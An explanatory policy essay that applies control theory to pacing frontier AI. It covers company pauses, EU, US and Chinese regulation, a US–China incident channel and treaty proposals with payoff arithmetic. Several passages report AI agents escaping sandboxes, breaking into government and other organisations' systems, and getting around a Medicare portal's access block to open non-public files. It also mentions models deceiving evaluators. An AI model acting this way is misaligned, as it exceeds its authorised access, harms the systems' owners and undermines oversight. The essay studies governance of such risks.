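2. **Coordination in democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
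3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In a control diagram, embedded evaluators are a feedback channel. They can help an outsider learn whether a company is being careful, which may be very useful in a trust dilemma. But Amodei does not describe them as having the power to stop a training run. The feedback may also be weaker than he promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

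The replies were mostly friendly. The day before the essay came out, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. He now agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, endorsed the call but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would leave much of the race going, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

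ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to a delay Meta had made on its own. If a company can be trusted to delay when it needs to, adding a controller above it is less urgent.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down. A leader may benefit from a slowdown that preserves its lead, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

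### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back alone in 2026, which neither would have done if developers always behaved as they do in the first payoff table.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, a training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

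In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further breaches, including unauthorised access to government websites. On 1 December it was still unclear whether that pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first, large-scale stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said that no incident prompted the delay and that the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Earlier in the year, it held back its Mythos model from February to June.

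The delays ranged from two weeks to about four months, and most covered one model or one stage of training, though OpenAI's September pause was broader. It is harder to judge how much the delays hurt the companies competitively, because the evidence comes mainly from the companies themselves. OpenAI called the setback from its September pause serious. According to its president, Greg Brockman, a quarter of production engineering projects stopped while staff concentrated on security.

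According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. The commentary also reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Yet Anthropic released other new models in September and November. Its shares rose on the morning it announced the pretraining delay, but the commentary acknowledges that a stock index was adding the company that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

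The same commentary points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could check when pretraining began. Its author believes some delay happened, because the prospectus mentioned one and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Leveson's principle that a control system can perform no better than its measuring channel applies here, because an outside controller that relied on announcements would not know whether a developer had kept to a pause.

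The 14-day wait is a much smaller restraint. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, in which case six 14-day waits would add only twelve weeks.

These pauses are still evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, that no developer can stop unless its rivals stop too. They fit a weaker version fairly well. OpenAI stopped after incidents had made the danger more obvious, which would raise the loss it expected from going fast. Anthropic held back while it was ahead, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader can take more precautions without losing its lead than a team in a close race can. Neither company's pause bound the other,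 so the joint constraint remained unenforced.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others toward better practices, for instance when job candidates who turn down its competitors tell them why. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. A company that races to set a good example therefore pushes its rivals both to improve their practices and to move faster, and it has no direct control over which effect is larger.

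### One level up

In his second essay, Amodei also says that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His limit on how far a company should slow down therefore comes from a race between states, one level above the companies in the diagram.

In a race between states, governments take the places of developers in the diagram. The American and Chinese governments are each a controller for the companies in their own country, and they compete with each other. They share a risk, as two companies do, but there is no controller above them both.

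The race between states can also weaken control inside each one. A government in a race wants to keep its developers safe and to keep them ahead, and these goals will sometimes conflict. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

The payoff table can also represent states, with different values. At *p* = 0.8, racing stops being worthwhile once the expected loss is more than six times the value of the lead. A state might reach that point sooner than a company, since a catastrophe could kill its citizens as well as ruin its businesses. But it might also value the lead far more, especially if it expects a military advantage. Officials who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would put the added risk of going fast well below 5 points, which would raise the threshold.

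Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips while pursuing cooperation on safety, so that it can slow down without losing its lead. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and that fear of China is a fairly weak reason not to slow down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a wider lead lets the leader be safer, which supports the chip restrictions.

The same model also gives a reason for caution about restrictions, because the leader's level of safety depends on its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If restrictions doubled both the American lead and the enmity, the level of safety the leader could maintain would not change. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony.

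## Which controls do governments already hold over developers, and where do they stop?

Governments form the layer directly above the companies, and several already regulate frontier developers. The European Union can take a model off its market. California and New York have disclosure laws, China regulates AI services offered to its public, and the US federal government has a voluntary accord. The table applies Ashby's four conditions to each government and adds the time lag.

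| Authority | Goal | Means of action | Model and observability | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (AI Act) | Limit large-scale risks in the EU | Fines, binding commitments, removal from the EU market | Can demand documents and model weights, but depends heavily on companies' own reports | Can ban urgently; still asking questions four months after its powers began |
| California (SB 53) | Make developers disclose catastrophic risks | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Usually 15 days from discovery of an incident |
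| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same as California's | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Published safety protocols and incident reports | 72 hours from identifying an incident |
| US federal government (White House accord) | Self-policing, alongside American leadership in AI | None in law | Auditors whom the companies agree to accept | Task force report due around February 2027 |
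| China (rules on public AI services) | Security, content control and user protection | Conditions on launching and running a service | Can inspect training data and algorithms | Some checks before launch, no continuing outside access during training |

### The EU and the testing gap

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its goal is fairly close to the one a controller above developers would need. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

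The office can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can also ask for changes, restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

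A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access. But the summary on the European Commission's *Article 101* page puts withheld information under the same 3% limit as other infringements, so the higher figure is probably right.

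In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed procedures. Evaluators may get source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This is close to what Amodei promised his embedded evaluators, except that developers are legally required to provide it, and it lasts for one evaluation rather than throughout development.

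The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings, if the risk is urgent and there appears to be an infringement. Fines take longer, since a developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and the Commission has five years to impose a fine.

These are substantial powers over a model that a company wants to sell in Europe. However, the Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Anthropic models that broke into three other organisations were all being tested at the time. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach.

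The Act arguably also covers some activity before release. Apollo Research argues that using a system inside the company may count as deployment and so fall under the Act, though earlier training and experiments would stay outside it. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the duty to assess and reduce risks also extends to risks from developing a model. Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so it should learn of some models before release.

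Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a compromise offered by a Commission official, under which the rules would not apply during testing but would start to apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On this reading, the Commission gets its authority only after containment has failed. That may be reasonable for imposing a fine, but it's too late to prevent the escape. Prevention would depend on the prospect of a fine making developers more careful beforehand.

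The investigation has moved slowly so far. Both companies had spoken to the Commission by the end of July and later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, followed by more questions on 6 November, and received replies on 24 November. In December the Commission had still only asked for information, although Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might open that month or in January.

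Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, acknowledged the observability problem in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies had reported incidents, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report cannot fix that, because a company can only report what it has noticed.

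Evaluations could give the AI Office a second source of information, if it has enough staff to carry them out. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to expand the unit to at least 160 staff by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter with a similar complaint, that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

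### American disclosure laws and a voluntary accord

California has an advantage over Brussels because several leading developers are headquartered in the state. SB 53 also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, so the state may learn about some dangers before a product launch. The attorney general can seek penalties if a developer fails to publish or report as required, or breaks its own published framework, but the law gives the state no general power to stop a training run, even if it learns of a danger.

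New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It has a shorter reporting deadline, but it also works mainly through disclosure. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. More state laws might improve the flow of information, but they would not give any American state authority over a company training models in China.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. The five competing developers have therefore made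 the same promises, but the accord does not place a controller above them.

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes its job as coordinating the federal response, and notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

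Under its charter, the Force is to review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and to recommend a stronger federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Better reporting would improve observability. But if the Force recommends only what current law allows, the federal government will still have no general power to halt a dangerous training run.

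Congress could create a top-level controller for AI developers. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. A new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. He has argued that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, but it isn't clear how that would help when an AI agent breaks into a system nobody told it to attack.

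### China regulates the service

China's binding rules, like the EU's, depend largely on whether a company offers a product or service to the public. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that a company providing generative AI to people in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. After launch it has further duties, such as controlling content and labelling what its AI generates. Regulators can also examine how the company trained the model, including its data and algorithms.

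A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, covers the risks closest to those of the summer's incidents, such as models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators or breaking out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and it gives independent evaluators no legal right to ongoing access to a model during training.

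Zhao points out that the service rules also weaken when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Releasing the weights may not by itself count as providing a service, and the developer cannot easily recall the copies. So China has a process model that includes the relevant dangers, but its strongest means of action applies to a different stage of the process.

### Twelve weeks in Australia

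A small incident in Australia shows how these delays affect a government's options. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, research spending on medicines. When a Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent made the server run its instructions and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

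Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from emails and texts tabled in parliament. (It dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.)

| Date | What happened | Control action possible |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent got into the portal | OpenAI could have stopped the agent. Australia had only the portal's own defences. |
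| 12 August | OpenAI had recorded the breach by this date | OpenAI could tighten its safeguards and warn Australia, which still knew nothing. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | The agency could close or repair the portal, once somebody read the email. |
| 11–15 September | Staff found the email, began repairs and confirmed the flaw | The agency could look for other intruders and bring in the national cyber agency. |
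| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | Investigators could start to use the company's evidence. |
| 24 September | The prime minister announced the breach | The government could set up a taskforce, consider a criminal referral and plan new laws. |

Bot Mutiny, a blog relaying reporting by the *Guardian*, describes the last step before the announcement in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The government also lost time, because its AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

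By the time Australia could act, it could repair its own server and investigate, but it could no longer stop the agent. For 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI also knew about a hole in a government server that the government was unaware of, and someone else could have used it. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

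A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. New York's 72 hours, counted from 12 August, would have brought the warning forward by 26 days. It would not have shortened the 55 days before that, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach. And some reporting laws might not cover a similar case at all. Under SB 53, for example, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. (An AI that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.)

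The Australian government now has more reason to pass dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Such a law could punish an intrusion into an Australian server or set conditions for selling AI in Australia. Australian officials would find it much harder to inspect or interrupt an internal test while it was running in the United States.

### Safe at home, unsafe together

Even if these problems were solved, and the United States and China each had a fast, well-informed regulator that cared only about safety, the joint constraint could still be violated. In the earlier example, the public's limit of 5 percentage points leaves room for only one careless developer. If each regulator allows one, each country stays within the limit on its own, but the total is 10 points, and neither regulator can order the other country's developer to be careful.

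Governments also want their own companies to win. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", in an interview quoted by Khaleej Times. He argued that being first would make it easier to deal with AI's dangers, so he may see no conflict between the two goals. Europe faces the same tension. Fortune (2026) describes the AI Office's new enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition.

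A controller can be suitable even if it has two goals. Air traffic controllers balance safety against traffic, but they have no airline of their own to favour. A government regulating frontier AI is more like an air traffic controller who owns one of the airlines. Unlike a neutral controller, it has a reason to relax a safety rule that would make its own companies lose their lead.

### Could one large regulator be enough?

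A controller may not need authority over every developer. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government could regulate most of them by itself. Fewer are based in the EU, but its market may be too valuable for a developer to abandon.

The American version of this reply is quite strong. Suppose there are six frontier developers, five of them American, and each careless one adds 5 points of risk. If all six are careless, the total is 30 points. A US regulator that made its five developers careful would reduce the total to 5, just within the public's limit, so no international controller would be necessary. But if two developers were outside the regulator's reach, the total would be 10 points, which is over the limit despite the large improvement.

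This assumes that developers outside the United States stay as dangerous as they were. They might become more careful if the American companies stopped racing them, or they might catch up and build more dangerous models while the American companies slowed down. In that case, the regulator would have to decide whether to keep a rule that was causing the country to lose its lead, and the present administration has said fairly clearly which it would choose. The United States could therefore control most of the frontier for now, but it hasn't passed the law or adopted the goal.

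The EU's position is almost the reverse, with legal powers but weaker leverage. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3% of annual turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But in the earlier payoff table, a penalty had to exceed a tenth of the value of the lead to stop a developer from racing. A 3% fine would do that only if the company valued the lead at less than 30% of a year's turnover, and a company that expects advanced AI to transform the economy would probably value it at much more.

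Removing a model from the European market is a bigger threat, especially to a company with many European customers. It would also protect Europeans from some harms caused by using the model. But the company could keep training in California and use the model internally, including to help build the next one. The ban might also start a dispute with Washington, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The EU's influence over training therefore depends on how much developers want to sell in Europe.

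## Could an international agreement fill the role?

No government has authority over every frontier developer, but governments that each have authority over some of them could agree to use it in the same way. An agreement that included both the United States and China might fill the top position in the control structure without a world government. Whether it would count as a controller would depend on its terms.

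### What the agreement would have to supply

A joint declaration that AI should be safe would not be enough. To work as a controller, an agreement needs four things:

- **A shared constraint.** Every party accepts the same limit, stated precisely enough for someone to tell when a developer has crossed it.
- **A way to decide on breaches.** A body or a procedure settles whether a party has broken the limit.
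- **Independent feedback.** The evidence does not all come from the party under inspection.
- **A sanction.** A breach costs the party something, or someone can stop it.

In Ashby's terms, an agreement's constraint is its goal, its feedback provides observability, and its sanction is its means of action. Unlike a thermostat, an agreement needs a procedure for deciding whether a party has breached it, because the parties may disagree about the facts. They also need a roughly correct process model of what makes AI development dangerous.

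States can set up a body above themselves, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Or they can check one another, as the United States and Russia did when they verified each other's cuts in nuclear weapons under the START treaties. In a control diagram, a body like the IAEA is a new box above the governments, while mutual checking adds arrows between them and leaves the top position empty. Mutual checking might still enforce the constraint, but only if each side is willing to act against a breach by the other.

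### A ban on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

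Under Article I of the MIRI draft, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Parties must also support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against such development in non-member states.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft limits the computation used in training. It also presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what a developer intended.

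Article IV sets the limits. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation of the kind computers perform in training.

| Computation in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer's country reports the run in advance, with the code and data. Inspectors must approve it, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. |
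| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |

For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have been illegal under these limits.

A fixed limit would also loosen over time. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the legal maximum could match a run today that used nine times as much computation, which is more than either of those models used. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods too, and lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. The change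 lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approves it.

Article III sets up that council, with the United States and China as its first members. The council appoints the head of the technical body. It needs consensus for any proactive decision, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

Requiring both countries to agree sometimes helps safety and sometimes doesn't. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve a monitored run in writing before it begins. If they disagree, the run doesn't start, which is the safer outcome. Once a run is under way, the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying behaviour, but Washington could veto the order if the run is American. The wording of Article III apparently also allows a council member to block a challenge inspection (a visit to a site where another party suspects a breach)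 on its own territory.

So the draft creates a controller above every party except the United States and China. Scher and colleagues intend those two to mostly check each other. Each would use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, so neither would have to rely on the other's reports or on the technical body. Neither country would probably join without the vetoes.

Non-members would face the harshest treatment. The parties would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could add economic sanctions. If a country still seemed to be working toward superintelligence, members could escalate to other ways to disrupt the project. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

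### Certifying countries

The MIRI draft would put inspectors at individual training sites. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less intrusive body, the International AI Organization, which would certify countries instead of companies or projects. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would decide whether that government's oversight met international standards.

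*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes enforcing the standards through trade. States could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised hardware to those countries. Certification could itself require both measures, in which case a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certification.

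This is the kind of delegation Leveson recommends, since a national regulator is closer to a company than an international body is. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares this arrangement to the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping. But a certificate describes a country's rules and oversight in general, so it could remain valid while one company there started a dangerous training run.

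The trade sanction would probably work best on countries that need foreign markets and foreign chips. It would be much harder to use against the United States. If businesses around the world depend on American models, a ban on goods made with American AI would also harm the countries imposing it.

The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which is a serious gap if the race is between states. Leaving out military AI may make the proposal easier to negotiate, but a government that wanted to escape the standards could move its most advanced training into a military programme.

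### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries only need to agree that neither benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help cause a biological catastrophe. Wagman says they don't need to agree on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI. Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and was one of the models for the certification scheme.

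She would not have them negotiate a permanent speed limit. Instead, they would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs showed capabilities outrunning safeguards. Her examples include:

- a rapid increase in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- a sharp rise in dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
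- an unusual increase in the use of computing power
- development practices that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

The trigger is therefore evidence of approaching danger, whereas in the MIRI draft it is the size of a training run. Wagman's signs are closer to the hazard but harder to observe from outside. A foreign government might notice a surge in computing power but would struggle to learn how much research a company's models were doing. The signs also leave room for dispute. If "rapid" has no agreed number, a government that wants to keep going can deny that the increase was rapid.

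Wagman thinks embedded evaluators could help inside a company but would not by themselves tell Beijing what an American company was doing. Countries outside the pact are a less immediate problem, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China alone stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Wagman believes perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

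### How much detection is enough?

The earlier payoff table gives a rough idea of how much detection that would take. In that table, a developer gained 10 by going fast, whatever its rival did. Suppose the same numbers apply to two states in a pact, and that a state caught breaching it faces a sanction that lowers its payoff by 40. If inspectors catch a breach with probability *q*, cheating changes the state's expected payoff by 10 − 40*q*. This is negative when *q* is above 0.25, so inspectors need to catch more than 25% of breaches.

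Several fairly weak inspections could achieve this together. If each inspection independently has a 10% chance of finding a breach, three will find it about 27% of the time. Real inspections would be less independent, because a site hidden well enough to escape one may escape all of them.

The 25% figure also depends on several assumptions:

- **No false alarms.** If inspectors wrongly sanctioned a compliant state 10% of the time, complying would be less attractive, and detection would have to exceed 35%.
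- **A modest prize.** If the lead were worth 200 instead of 100, going fast would gain 40. Even certain detection would then only cancel the gain.
- **A sanction that still works after the race.** If the winner can ignore the sanction, a fast state facing a careful one will pay only in the 20% of cases where it loses, and the expected cost is at most 8. Cheating would still be worthwhile, so inspectors have to find the breach before someone wins.

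The sanction could be a trade restriction or the end of the pact. If a state cheats and its rival starts racing again, the cheating state gets 10 instead of 50 in the next round. The threat is believable because racing is also the better response to a rival that is racing. Two states might therefore enforce a pact with no body above them, provided the race has more rounds like this one and neither knows which will be the last.

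But carrying out this threat would violate the constraint the pact was meant to protect. When the second state starts racing, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 5% to 10%. A sanction that doesn't involve building dangerous AI would be safer, even if it hurt the cheating state no more than racing would.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Actual diplomacy is far from any of these proposals. The US and Chinese governments discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026 but did not formalise it then, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent held the dialogue's first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

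Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

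In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

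Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared constraint on AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

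The dialogue's second session was due by the end of November. Reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' meeting but no separate session, so it is unclear whether one took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

The table applies the four conditions of control to what the two governments have announced.

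| Arrangement | Goal | Means of action | Model | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | No limit on developers | None | Alerts could correct a false picture of an incident | Only what the other government reports |
| AI dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | None | Could improve if the two sides share testing methods | Only what each side chooses to share |
| Understanding on military AI | A human involved in major operations | None announced | No public definition of "major" or "involved" | None announced |

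The incident channel supplies feedback but no constraint, though it may still be useful. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that it could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis without requiring the two sides to trust each other first. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's computers, a quick call might prevent officials from treating it as a deliberate attack. That would reduce the risk of conflict, but it wouldn't affect how either country trained its models.

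Alerts could also come late, as OpenAI's warning to Australia did. With the new channel, a company would have to notice an incident and tell its own government, which would then have to decide whether to tell a rival government. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, notes that the companies are not part of the arrangement. Earlier lines of communication have not always worked either. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

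### The United Nations

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea of an international AI organisation similar to the IAEA, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. More recently he urged the United States and China to talk about AI (Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026)). In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

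The panel could help governments form a common process model, which would be valuable if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. However, neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a developer to do anything. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it could not act against either country. The UN might therefore host an agreement or provide the evidence for one, but the power to enforce it against the two leading states would have to come from elsewhere.

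### Distrust

On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. This dispute gives reason to doubt that the two governments would keep a promise to slow down AI development.

Scher and colleagues agree that neither side would believe the other's declarations, so their draft relies on inspections and intelligence. The detection calculation similarly requires a reasonable chance of catching a cheat, but no confidence in anyone's good faith. Verifying compliance might depend heavily on tracking AI chips, which has its own technical problems.

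James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, is more sceptical. When asked at a Brookings Institution event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he said "the short answer is no" (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). He argued that the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. In control terms, they have no shared process model, and they cannot use inspections to work out what to inspect for.

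Others at the event suggested starting with less. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on problems such as how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test. These proposals are compatible with a treaty, since Scher and colleagues would also begin with confidence-building and transparency and add the binding parts later. The September channel could be an early step of that kind, although neither government is committed to taking another.

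### Second place and the shrinking lead

Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop China from catching up, which gives it its own reason to be wary of an agreement. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, estimated that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. A freeze now would leave China in a better position than one at the start of 2026, but it might stop China just before it caught up.

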